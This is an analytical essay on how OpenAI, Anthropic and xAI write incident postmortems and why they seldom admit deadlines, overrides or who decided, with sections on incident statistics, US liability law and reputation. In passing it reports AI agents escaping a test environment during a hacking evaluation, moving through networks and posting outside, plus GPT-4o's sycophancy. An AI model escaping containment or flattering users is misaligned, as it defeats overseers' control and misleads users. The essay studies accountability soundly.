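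OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when it had to. It had recently stopped training its most advanced models and announced that it wouldn't release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised. But those decisions came after the break-in, while Robinson was describing more than three years of work. His signed, first-hand account carries considerable weight as a description of the culture. It is weaker evidence about any particular incident, because coverage of the essay mentions no specific test that OpenAI cut short to meet a date.

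Will DePue, a researcher who had left OpenAI in April, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition was so intense. He was writing about the industry's leaders in general and their defenses against foreign adversaries, so his post doesn't show what anyone decided about the July tests.

Current employees risk more by speaking. In early October OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied that the firings had anything to do with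 their safety concerns. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He also wrote that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the dismissals. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Wang as warning that remaining staff would conclude that anyone who raised concerns could be next. If they did, more of the evidence about deadlines will come from people who have left or won't give their names. The two employees in the Times story, though, were anonymous because OpenAI hadn't authorized them to speak.

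### Similar complaints in earlier years

The accounts of 2026 resemble a dispute over the original release of GPT-4o, the model whose update OpenAI had to withdraw a year later. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that, according to three unnamed employees, OpenAI had rushed its safety tests to meet a May launch date. In a summary of the report for the news site Rappler, Rav Ayag quotes one of them as saying that the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and had "basically failed at the process".

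Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, answered that the company "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the process may have been very stressful for employees. OpenAI had also spent hundreds of thousands of dollars to have human evaluators in several cities ready to run tests, which suggests that it cared about testing.

The party is weak evidence, because almost any company would plan one before the final tests were done. It would be more useful to know which tests OpenAI shortened, what it skipped, and whether a bad result could have delayed the launch, but Ayag's summary includes none of this. Held conceded that staff were under pressure and denied that this had affected the outcome. She may have been right, but outsiders had no way to check.

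In the month of the launch, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned and said that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Like Robinson, he criticized the company's priorities in general.

Employees objected in 2024 that OpenAI had too little time to test GPT-4o before releasing it, and in 2026 that it wasn't properly monitoring its models during the July tests. The second problem is easier to overlook, because a company under pressure can complete every planned evaluation on schedule while nobody monitors the agents being tested.

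In November 2026 Reuters reported that warnings about security went back even further. In the full report, published by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, five unnamed people say that staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employees took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

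Most of these warnings were about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, so they shouldn't be counted as predictions of the July break-in. The most closely related complaint came from three of the sources, who said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers test models. They said staff often modified those tools and OpenAI didn't always check the changes. But in its August post, OpenAI wrote that it had "tested and validated" the environment the agents escaped from. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI tested the environment and someone later changed it or something connected to it.

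Elana Widmann, another OpenAI spokesperson, told Reuters that the company was among the most targeted in the world and invested heavily in security. OpenAI said it now regularly reviews its internal tools but didn't say when the reviews began. Reuters also pointed out that more layers of security can slow research and possibly complicate plans for a stock market listing, so stronger controls might have threatened deadlines for both.

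### Why a deadline seldom appears as a cause

A deadline makes a failure more likely without directly causing it, so its role is hard to prove. Suppose the medicine assistant had a second fault, a wrong answer about a rare drug combination that appeared in one of every 1,000 conversations. If staff read 100 conversations a day during the A/B test, they would have a 74% chance of missing the fault in three days, compared with 25% in the full 14 days. Because even the full test would have missed it one time in four, nobody could prove that the trade fair was to blame. Engineers can confirm that a faulty script caused wrong doses by removing it and checking that the errors stop, but they cannot rerun the launch with eleven more days of testing.

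A deadline also affects many small choices made by different people. Before the July break-in, people at OpenAI decided which runs to monitor, whether to stop an evaluation after an alert, and when to restart the tests. More time might have changed each decision a little, but each also had a possible justification unrelated to time. Monitoring uses computing power, hacking tests produce signs of hacking, and the responders had fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Someone reviewing the decisions one at a time would probably record a gap in monitoring, a weak rule for escalation and an unclear line of authority. The reviewer could be right about all three but would miss that the schedule had pushed every decision in the same direction.

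Other companies have also acknowledged working quickly without treating speed as the main problem. Anthropic admitted that it had produced training environments faster than it could vet them, but treated this mainly as a quality control problem. Irregular mentioned its customers' short testing windows as background and said it was not citing them as a cause.

People also seldom put pressure to hurry in writing. A manager can shorten a test by asking in a meeting whether it really needs another week, and colleagues who know the launch date may shorten it without being asked. If the executives replied to the two OpenAI employees by email, that written record is unusual. Outsiders find conversations harder to use as evidence than documents, even when they work inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations that will assess its safety work. Mowshowitz, in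 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an employee recalled a manager telling the team to hurry, Apollo would find that hard to establish without OpenAI's confirmation.

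Companies and their employees also describe the gap between models and safeguards differently. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company needed to move faster on security, and in November OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint". The employees mostly described the models as moving too fast. Speeding up safeguards takes more engineers and better tools, which OpenAI has provided. Reuters reported that an OpenAI executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. Slowing down the models means fewer or later releases, which cost more and which only senior leaders can order.

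Finally, competitors face the same pressure. MK's *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), drawing on The Guardian, reports that Robinson considers incidents like the one at Hugging Face typical of the industry, given how fast people work. When every rival is hurrying, haste can seem like a condition of the business rather than a company's own choice. A company that named haste as a cause would also have to explain why it wouldn't happen again, and it could hardly promise that its rivals would slow down.

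But even under competition, people inside the company set launch dates and decide whether an evaluation continues after an alert, and they can decide differently. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers objected, although its rivals were presumably no less of a threat than they had been in June.

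## How often organizational failures are admitted, and how specifically

OpenAI's documents on the Hugging Face break-in don't mention a deadline, although emails and employees suggest that one mattered. But OpenAI had admitted overriding its testers a year earlier, and Anthropic has twice admitted that its release checks were too weak. Knowing how often companies disclose the causes of their failures at all helps in judging whether such admissions are rare.

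### What researchers have counted

The Verica Open Incident Database, or VOID, collects public reports of software failures from many companies. When it opened in 2021, it held 1,803 reports from 598 organizations, and only a quarter of them identified a root cause, according to ITOps Times. A year later it covered nearly 10,000 incidents. Companies may have left out root causes for reasons other than secrecy. Nash (2022), in *Tales from the VOID*, argued that root cause analysis can make people less likely to admit mistakes. When people reduce an incident to one cause, they tend to mislabel it "operator error", according to InfoQ.

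Most public reports are also too short to contain an admission. For *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Aldea (2025) started with 1,268 VOID reports from 2022 to 2024 and discarded every one under 750 characters. The short reports typically contained little more than the news that a service had failed and recovered. Aldea then used a language model to sort the remaining 348 reports, or 27%, by cause.

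For *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) collected 3,087 public reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They could extract root causes only from Microsoft's 127 reports, because Amazon and Google don't disclose detailed causes.

Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, counted how many incident reports for language model services included a postmortem. Up to August 2024, OpenAI had published one for 29 of its 365 reports, Anthropic for 2 of 141, and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, for 2 of 36, or 6% overall.

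Four analyses break incidents down by cause or trigger. Three of them use companies' internal records, so they cover what engineers wrote for each other, not what the companies told the public.

| Source | Sample | Main categories | Closest to an organizational failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* | Thousands of internal postmortems, 2010–2017 | Triggers: new software versions 37%, configuration changes 31%, changes in user behavior 9% | None among the triggers |
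| Aldea | 301 public VOID reports, after removing planned maintenance | Code defects 28%, capacity problems 26%, "other" 26% | No such category |
| Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* | Severe incidents at Microsoft, 2020–2024; number withheld | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code 21.5%, customers' misuse 14.1% | "Operation error", 12.7% |
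| Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | 156 severe incidents at Microsoft, April–June 2025 | Software that runs the models 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16% | "Operational failures", 4% |

The figures in the last column overstate how often companies admit organizational failures. Chen and colleagues' operation errors are slips by people doing the work, such as using expired credentials. These would count as unsafe acts, the lowest level of the HFACS scheme from aviation, and they don't show whether the operator was rushed or who should have checked the work. Ranganathan and colleagues counted only six operational failures, including misconfigured alerts and badly balanced traffic, and only about two of the six happened during a rollout.

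The labeling rules probably push the figures down, too. When an incident had several causes, Ranganathan and colleagues kept whichever came first in its summary, and Chen and colleagues kept the most prominent one. An engineer summarizing an outage will usually start with what broke, so a hasty approval that let the broken part through would seldom be recorded as the cause. In Aldea's thesis, a little over half of the incidents followed a software change. Someone decided to make each of those changes, but the categories don't capture whether the decision was sound.

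Google comes closest to counting organizational failures properly. It records an outage's trigger separately from its root cause, and its example of a systemic root cause, "immature change deployment planning", is an organizational failure. Engineers can therefore evidently track such failures when their template covers more than the trigger.

None of these studies has a separate category for incidents in which a model's behavior was the problem, such as GPT-4o's flattery or Grok's praise of Hitler. Chen and colleagues come closest, reporting that in 14.5% of the severe incidents they studied, the service ran but returned bad output because the model's answers got worse or a content filter malfunctioned. But they trace incidents to causes such as faulty chips, wrong settings and buggy code, and have no category for a poorly chosen training signal or a launch approved too early. Pittaras and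 McGregor classified publicly known AI incidents, but by technical cause. These counts therefore can't show how often AI companies admit organizational failures, and the only way to learn more is to read the write-ups.

### Seven write-ups compared

The table below compares seven write-ups by OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's technical report and shorter post of August 2026 count as one. xAI's are brief statements, not full postmortems.

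"Yes" means the company stated the cause openly. "Partly" means it only implied the cause, for instance by promising a fix that would otherwise have been unnecessary, or described something close to it. Missed tests include monitoring that wasn't running. An override counts as "partly" when the company set aside a warning from a test or an automated alert rather than from a person.

The last column gives the clearest organizational failure in each write-up and how many of the five questions the company answered about it. Each question is worth one point. The marking is generous, so a thin or disputed answer still gets the point, and the date a decision took effect counts as the date of the decision. The fourth question has two parts, the information and the objection, each worth half a point. An answer that gives only "we" as the role gets no point.

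| Write-up | Technical cause | Missed test | Override | Deadline | Ownership gap | Clearest organizational failure and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Launching despite testers' doubts: 4 |
| xAI, May 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | A prompt change that bypassed review: 2 |
| xAI, July 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | No | None admitted |
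| Anthropic, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Relying on noisy evaluations: 1 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Lowering the default effort: 3½ |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Dismissing warnings about training environments: 3½ |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Letting a test continue after an alert: 3 |

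The bottom row is a good one to work through, because OpenAI answered some of the questions about it only halfway.

1. What did the company decide? It let a hacking evaluation continue after an alert about suspicious activity. One point.
2. When? On 27 June. One point.
3. Which role decided? On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, but OpenAI didn't identify who accepted the advice. Half a point.
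4. On what information, against what objection? The staff knew that agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network. OpenAI didn't mention whether anyone disagreed. Half a point.
5. Why? OpenAI didn't give the staff's reasons. No point.

That makes 3. OpenAI could have earned another half point simply by writing that nobody had objected, if that was true.

Choosing the clearest failure is the most debatable step. Anthropic's August 2026 post scored 3½ because it described human reviewers who wrongly dismissed automated warnings as false positives. But the company never showed that this contributed to the break-ins. A reader who chose its other admission, that its security work had overlooked tests run by outside companies, would have given the post 1 or 2.

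On this reading, six of the seven write-ups contain at least a vague process admission, and xAI's July 2025 statement contains none. No admission is complete. OpenAI's May 2025 post comes closest, missing only the point for the role.

An admission can also be easy to overlook. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote near the top of its report that the problems were "due to infrastructure bugs alone". Much further down, it admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The two statements are compatible, since the bugs degraded the answers and the evaluations failed to catch the bugs. But someone who stopped after the opening would have learned only about the technical problem.

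### Missed tests, overrides and deadlines

Companies do admit missed tests more often. Five of the seven write-ups mention one. Only one describes an outright override, and three more describe people setting aside a warning from a test or alert. None names a deadline as a cause, though Anthropic came closest when it remarked in August 2026 that it had been producing training environments faster than it could vet them.

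Even completely candid companies would report more missed tests than overrides, so the numbers in the table don't prove that anyone left an override out. When a fault reaches users, some check has nearly always missed it, unless somebody skipped the check or ignored its result. An override also requires that someone had doubts beforehand, and often nobody had any.

Better evidence comes from the few cases in which outsiders learned something that the write-up omitted. OpenAI's documents on the break-in leave out the schedule pressure that The New York Times reported, and its post on GPT-4o described the testers' objection more vaguely than employees did to the newspaper. These are only two cases, both from the same newspaper and about the same company, but they fit the idea that a company will admit to a missed test more readily than to a schedule it chose to keep.

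In all three partial overrides, the ignored warning came from a machine. Anthropic's tests showed "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort, its software flagged suspect training environments, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert. Because false alarms are familiar, readers can easily forgive someone for mistaking a real alarm for a false one. Chen and colleagues found that 11% of the incidents raised by automated monitors in Microsoft's generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in its other services. Ignoring a colleague who had used the product and disliked it is harder to explain. OpenAI admitted to doing that in a May 2025 post, which is one reason the post got so much attention.

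No company said outright that it had an ownership gap, where nobody was responsible for something, but four of the seven write-ups imply one, mostly through the remedies they promise. xAI, for example, promised that employees would no longer be able to change Grok's prompt without review. A remedy like this shows outsiders what was missing, but not whether an earlier arrangement had failed or none had existed.

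### Which roles the companies identify

Only two of the seven write-ups attribute a mistaken judgment to people in a particular role, and in both cases those people were doing the work, not approving it. Anthropic cited the reviewers who dismissed warnings about training environments, and OpenAI cited its on-call staff. OpenAI also mentioned its leaders, but only to say they had lacked information.

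For the two decisions that were most clearly made further up, the GPT-4o launch and the lower effort setting, the companies wrote "we". OpenAI's post on the launch doesn't even have an individual author; it is signed "OpenAI". The table therefore supports the suspicion that companies identify the deciding role mainly when it is a junior one, but with only two roles to go on, the support is weak. (On-call engineers can also be quite senior as engineers. What they lack is authority over launches.)

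There is a harmless explanation. Advice from a person on call is easy to trace afterwards, because that person has a shift, a log and a question to answer. Several people may share a launch decision, so "we" could be the most accurate word for who made it. It could also be a decent choice, if an executive prefers to share the blame with the team.

Anthropic and OpenAI could have named a team or position instead of writing "we," as OpenAI did for its on-call staff. This wouldn't have exposed anyone who wasn't already publicly connected with the products. Weeks before Anthropic's report, Boris Cherny had publicly defended the effort change as his team's work, and the Times reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the GPT-4o update. Neither fact establishes who made the final decision.

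### Limits of the comparison

Companies could be blaming deadlines fairly often in other write-ups, even though none of the seven in the table does. If one in five of all such write-ups blamed a deadline, a random sample of seven would still include no such case about 21% of the time.

These seven write-ups weren't chosen at random either. They cover some of the best-known incidents at three companies, and they are probably longer and franker than average because such incidents attract questions from journalists, regulators and customers. The sample leaves out Google and Meta, which described their share of the 2026 testing incidents in short statements and accepted little or no responsibility. Including those statements would have lowered the scores.

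One reader also labeled all seven write-ups, and nobody has labeled them a second time to check for consistency. Ranganathan and colleagues did this for 31 of their incidents, and the new labels matched the old ones about 90% of the time. Two careful readers would likely disagree about when "partly" applies to a write-up. The scores are reliable enough to separate OpenAI's 4 in May 2025 from Anthropic's 1 that September, but not to rank the write-ups that scored 3 or 3½.

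The table also covers only the write-ups, and people at these companies sometimes explain decisions elsewhere, as Cherny did with the effort setting. Anthropic ended its April report by announcing a new X account, set up partly to explain "product decisions and the reasoning behind them in depth". If the company uses it that way, the public could learn more about its decisions even if its future postmortems cover them less.

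The largest gap is the incidents that were never written up. In Chu and colleagues' outage figures, 94% of incident reports had no postmortem, and these were incidents the companies had at least acknowledged. Most were probably minor. But OpenAI also kept quiet about its agents' posts on a German wiki until outsiders revealed them, and Google did the same with Gemini's break-ins. Deciding not to publish is also an organizational decision, and a comparison of what companies published leaves it out.

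## Legal reasons to leave decisions out

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI more readily admit missing a problem than going ahead despite a warning, and when they describe a major product decision, they say "we" made it. Both habits make sense legally. The reasons below come mainly from US law because people who say ChatGPT harmed them have sued OpenAI in the US.

### From a defect to a known risk

An injured customer can sue on several grounds, each requiring different proof about the company's conduct. Under strict product liability, a company can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was careful. For negligence, the customer must show that a reasonable company would have acted differently. For recklessness, the customer must also show that the company knew of a serious risk and went ahead.

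Suppose a wrong dose hurts a child and the parents sue the company that made the medicine assistant. If the company has published a complete postmortem, the facts in it help the parents' case in different ways.

| Fact in the postmortem | What the parents could use it to prove |
|---|---|
| A script deleted patients' ages | The product was defective |
| None of the 2,000 test questions concerned children | The company tested carelessly |
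| A pharmacist reported an adult dose for a toddler | The company knew of the danger before launch |
| The head of product launched anyway, to be ready for a trade fair | Someone with authority accepted the danger for a commercial reason |

The defect and the careless testing alone could entitle the parents to medical costs and compensation for the child's suffering. The pharmacist's report and the launch decision could also expose the company to punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, section 3294 of the Civil Code allows punitive damages for malice, among other grounds. Malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. The plaintiff must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. A manager who read the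 pharmacist's report and launched anyway may have consciously disregarded the danger, which an engineer who never noticed the bug could not have done.

The US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a jury awarded the parents $2 million in compensation, punitive damages could still add as much as $18 million. California doesn't allow insurers to cover punitive damages.

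Who made the decision also matters. A corporation in California owes punitive damages only if an officer, a director or a "managing agent", roughly someone senior enough to set company policy, took part in the misconduct, authorized it or approved it afterwards. A postmortem that said "our head of product approved the update" instead of "we approved the update" would give the parents a good start on proving this.

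Overriding a warning isn't automatically reckless. If the head of product had asked a second pharmacist to check the answer and recorded why the report seemed mistaken, that record would help the company. The warning's content also matters. The vague unease that OpenAI attributed to its GPT-4o testers is poor evidence that anyone knew people could be hurt. The Slack channel on sycophancy that employees described to The New York Times would be better evidence. OpenAI's wording was therefore legally useful to it, but that doesn't show that a lawyer chose it, since the testers may have described their concerns that way.

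### Company posts in the complaints

US courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. Federal Rule of Evidence 801 exempts a company's own statements when plaintiffs use them against it, including statements employees made about their work while they worked there. A jury could therefore see a postmortem or a tester's Slack message. David Robinson published his essay on OpenAI's culture after he resigned, so a plaintiff would probably need him to testify instead.

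Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. In their *First Amended Complaint*, filed that October, they treat several of OpenAI's publications as admissions, including its first post on sycophancy, in which the company wrote that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contains the same sentence.

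OpenAI wrote that sentence about the update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025, after Adam Raine's death on 11 April. The family's lawyers use it as evidence about GPT-4o's design in general, with some basis, since Altman said the last few updates had made the model too sycophantic. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also cites the rollback, in a case about a woman who died that July, two months after OpenAI withdrew the update. A company lawyer reading these complaints would conclude that an admission about one bad release can be used against the whole product. The sentence came from OpenAI's shorter post, which didn't mention the testers, so saying little about the decision didn't keep the post out of the lawsuits.

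The Raines' lawsuit also shows how a technical disclosure can become evidence about a decision. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a post explaining that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations because parts of its safety training may degrade. OpenAI introduced this limitation with "We have learned over time", which meant it had known for a while. The Raines argue that OpenAI either found the problem in testing and released GPT-4o anyway, or found it later and kept the model on the market. Either way, they can claim that OpenAI chose to offer the model while knowing about the risk.

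Better testing created a similar difficulty. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests for self-harm instructions in OpenAI's single-prompt tests. In August 2025, OpenAI published results from a more realistic test with several rounds of conversation, in which GPT-4o scored 73.5%. Engineers would see the harder test as progress, but the Raines cite it as evidence that the earlier scores had concealed the danger.

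According to a *News Alert* (2025) on the case, the October amendment changed the theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct", which made OpenAI's intentions more important. The new evidence came from the company's published rules for its models. The Raines allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to keep talking, and that in February 2025 it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The February rules still included an instruction not to encourage self-harm. The family's lawyers said the new theory could increase the damages, Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time.

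Plaintiffs who want to prove intent need to show that the company made a decision. The Raines and Allan Brooks, who says ChatGPT drew him into delusions, both describe the harm as "not a glitch" and attribute it to "deliberate design choices". Brooks does so in an *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025). A postmortem that describes only a glitch supports the company's side.

The most damaging allegation about a decision comes from two lawsuits, not a company post. The Raine and Carrier complaints both allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o before its original launch in May 2024. They cite news reports and unnamed employees for the shortened testing, but no source for the overruling. An OpenAI spokesperson said in 2024 that the company hadn't cut corners. If OpenAI confirmed even part of the plaintiffs' account, they would have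 much stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation. The Raines are also suing ten unidentified employees, including people who allegedly "overrode recommendations to delay launch", and plan to add their names when they learn them. A postmortem that gave the role of whoever made the decision would make those people easier to identify.

A decision left out of a postmortem can still come out in court. Once a case gets far enough, plaintiffs can demand internal emails and messages and question employees under oath. But they first have to write a complaint with enough facts for a judge to let the case proceed, and for that they depend heavily on what is already public. Leaving a decision out can therefore delay a claim, and it may prevent one if a potential plaintiff never learns there was a decision to challenge.

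### Why remedies are safer to publish than causes

If a company makes a repair or takes another measure after an injury, and that measure would have made the injury less likely, plaintiffs in federal court can't use it to prove negligence, culpable conduct or a defect. This is Federal Rule of Evidence 407, and *28 USC Appendix Rule 407* gives its older wording. Without the rule, companies might put off repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. Plaintiffs may still use a repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the company disputes this, or challenging a witness's credibility.

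The rule covers more than hardware. *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, from a legal treatise, lists new company rules, changed warnings and the dismissal of employees as remedial measures, but generally excludes reviews conducted after an accident. If the maker of the medicine assistant gave pharmacists a veto after the child was hurt, the parents generally couldn't use the veto to prove negligence, but they might well be able to use the company's written explanation of why it was needed.

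*Rigsbee v. City County of Honolulu* (2019) concerned a death in the line of duty at the city's fire department. The department had written a report with a timeline, findings, contributing factors and recommendations. A federal court in Hawaii ruled that the report was admissible except for its recommendations.

Other courts have been more protective. In *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation* (2017), a federal court in Louisiana discussed conflicting decisions on investigation reports, including an approach in which the judge examines how far a report contains evidence of measures the company actually took. The courts there mostly agreed that test results and investigative findings fall outside the rule. Massachusetts courts have gone further and excluded the results of a defendant's investigation into an accident's causes, according to a state guide to evidence.

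A postmortem typically covers what happened, why it happened and what will change. In a court that followed *Rigsbee*, the promised changes would be the part least likely to be used against the company, and the account of causes the most likely. This fits AI companies' disclosures, which tend to reveal that a task had no owner through a promised fix, as xAI's did after the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt.

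However, the protection is too patchy to explain much on its own. A promise might not count as a measure that a company has taken. California's supreme court held in 1974 that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims. The Raines have made such claims against OpenAI in a California court, so they may be able to use some of its later safety changes against it.

### Inquiries run through lawyers

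A company can also try to keep its investigation confidential. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a plaintiff's lawyer can still ask a tester what she noticed. But these protections can keep plaintiffs from getting the most organized account of a failure, including its causes and warnings.

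Capital One, a US bank, tried this after a data breach in 2019 and failed. It already had a contract with Mandiant, a security company, to investigate any breach and write a report. On 20 July, shortly after confirming the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Four days later, the three firms signed a new agreement that Mandiant would do the work "as directed by counsel" and deliver its report to the lawyers. Mandiant finished the report in September.

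Customers who had sued the bank asked for the report, and in June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to hand it over. The court applied a two-part test in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*:

1. Was litigation a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report? Everyone agreed that it was.
2. Would Mandiant have written essentially the same report without the prospect of litigation? The bank had to prove that it wouldn't have, and it couldn't, because the old and new agreements described the same services.

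The court also considered how Capital One had used and paid for the report. The bank shared it with about 50 employees, its board, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested the bank needed the findings for ordinary business reasons. It had also paid Mandiant's original retainer from a budget for "business critical" expenses and only later relabeled some of the payments as legal costs.

Capital One argued that the ruling would push companies to hire unfamiliar investigators after a breach. The court replied that companies could protect the work by using different vendors, different instructions or separate teams. It also discussed a case in which the retailer Target kept a report confidential after running a second, unprotected investigation into how its breach had happened.

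A company that took this advice would end up with two accounts of an incident. Engineers would write one to repair the system, and perhaps to publish. Lawyers would supervise the other, which would deal with liability and therefore cover who knew what and who approved the launch. The public postmortem could then omit decisions without anyone having deleted them, because they were only ever in the lawyers' version.

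OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in suggests such an arrangement. In its section on the response, OpenAI thanks outside counsel and "third-party experts retained to assist counsel", including the security company CrowdStrike. But in the introduction, OpenAI gives CrowdStrike the more ordinary role of validating findings and helping to improve technology, policies and procedures. If OpenAI ever claimed protection for CrowdStrike's work, the phrase about counsel would help, but the ordinary purpose could count against it, as it did for Capital One. The report doesn't establish that OpenAI will make such a claim, and the introduction doesn't explain whether lawyers are running the separate review of how the company responds to such incidents.

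A company can also avoid a written report. After OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman in 2023, an outside inquiry examined his conduct. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites a New Yorker article whose sources said the board never received a report because nobody had written one. That inquiry wasn't about a product failure, but the same approach would work for one, though it would leave the company with less to learn from.

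### Regulators, investors and the risk of saying too little

State attorneys general can demand documents before they sue. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI. That August, Alabama also subpoenaed the company, about the Hugging Face incident, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios. In September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Investigators can therefore seek records of who approved a launch instead of relying on a published postmortem.

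Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, filed on 1 June 2026, shows how a company can get into trouble for saying too much or too little. The state quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes, as evidence that the company has known of the danger for years. But Florida also accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers, partly because its advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. A clear public warning would make it easier to prove that OpenAI knew of a danger, but harder to prove that it deceived consumers.

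Securities law creates a similar risk for companies that plan to list their shares, as OpenAI is reported to be doing. Federal rule 10b-5 forbids false statements and misleading half-truths in connection with the sale of shares. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't violate the part of the rule that covers statements, but a half-truth can. Investors in a public offering can also sue if the registration document omits a required fact, usually without proving that the company intended to mislead them. If a company told investors that a configuration error had caused an incident, while its executives knew they had rejected a warning about that error, investors could argue that the explanation was a half-truth. The warning would have to be important enough to affect the value of their shares. Under 10b-5, the company would be safer saying nothing about causes than disclosing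 only some of them.

Not disclosing a bug can be expensive. In 2018, Google staff found a bug in the social network Google+ that had exposed users' private profile data, and the company didn't announce it for months. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's legal and policy staff had warned executives in a memo that disclosure would probably trigger "immediate regulatory interest". Google said it had found no evidence that anyone had misused the data. Investors sued over the omission, an appeals court revived their case in 2021, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, later agreed to pay $350 million.

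Prompt candor can also reduce a penalty. Under the US guidelines for sentencing organizations, a company convicted of a federal crime starts with five points, and it can lose all five by reporting the offense promptly, cooperating fully and accepting responsibility. If the base fine is $10 million, the fine range is $10 million to $20 million with five points and $500,000 to $2 million with none. Few AI incidents are crimes, though, and a company can earn this reduction by telling the authorities without publishing anything. It can likewise meet a legal duty to report an incident to a regulator without informing its customers.

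### How far the law explains the wording

The Google+ memo and Capital One's contract both document the influence of legal risk. In the memo, staff warned about regulators before Google decided whether to disclose the bug. Capital One's contract routed an investigation through lawyers. For AI companies' postmortems, the best evidence is OpenAI's reference to experts assisting counsel. It shows that lawyers were involved in the response, but not that they removed anything from the report. The claim that lawyers discouraged Anthropic or OpenAI from identifying who approved a launch is an inference from the incentives.

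Anthropic's report on Claude Code is a good reason to be cautious about that inference. Users had lost time and money, but nobody claimed to have been injured, so punitive damages were presumably unlikely. Anthropic still wrote "we" and didn't mention whether anyone had objected. Habit, or a wish to protect colleagues, would explain that at least as well as fear of a lawsuit.

OpenAI has also published sentences that a cautious lawyer would probably have cut. It called the GPT-4o launch "the wrong call". In August 2026, while already facing several wrongful death suits, it wrote that signals before the Hugging Face break-in "should have" led to an earlier response, which is close to the language of negligence.

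## Reputation, readership and the blameless postmortem

Anthropic didn't identify who decided to lower Claude Code's effort setting, and concern for its reputation may explain this better than legal risk does. Readers judge a company partly by what a failure seems to reveal about it, and a coding mistake seems to reveal less than a decision to go ahead despite a warning.

### Competence and integrity

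Psychologists who study trust distinguish competence, the skills a job requires, from integrity, a commitment to principles that others find acceptable. In the medicine assistant case, the script that deleted patients' ages makes the engineers look careless. The head of product approved the release because of a trade fair, despite the pharmacist's report, and so looks like someone who put business ahead of children's safety.

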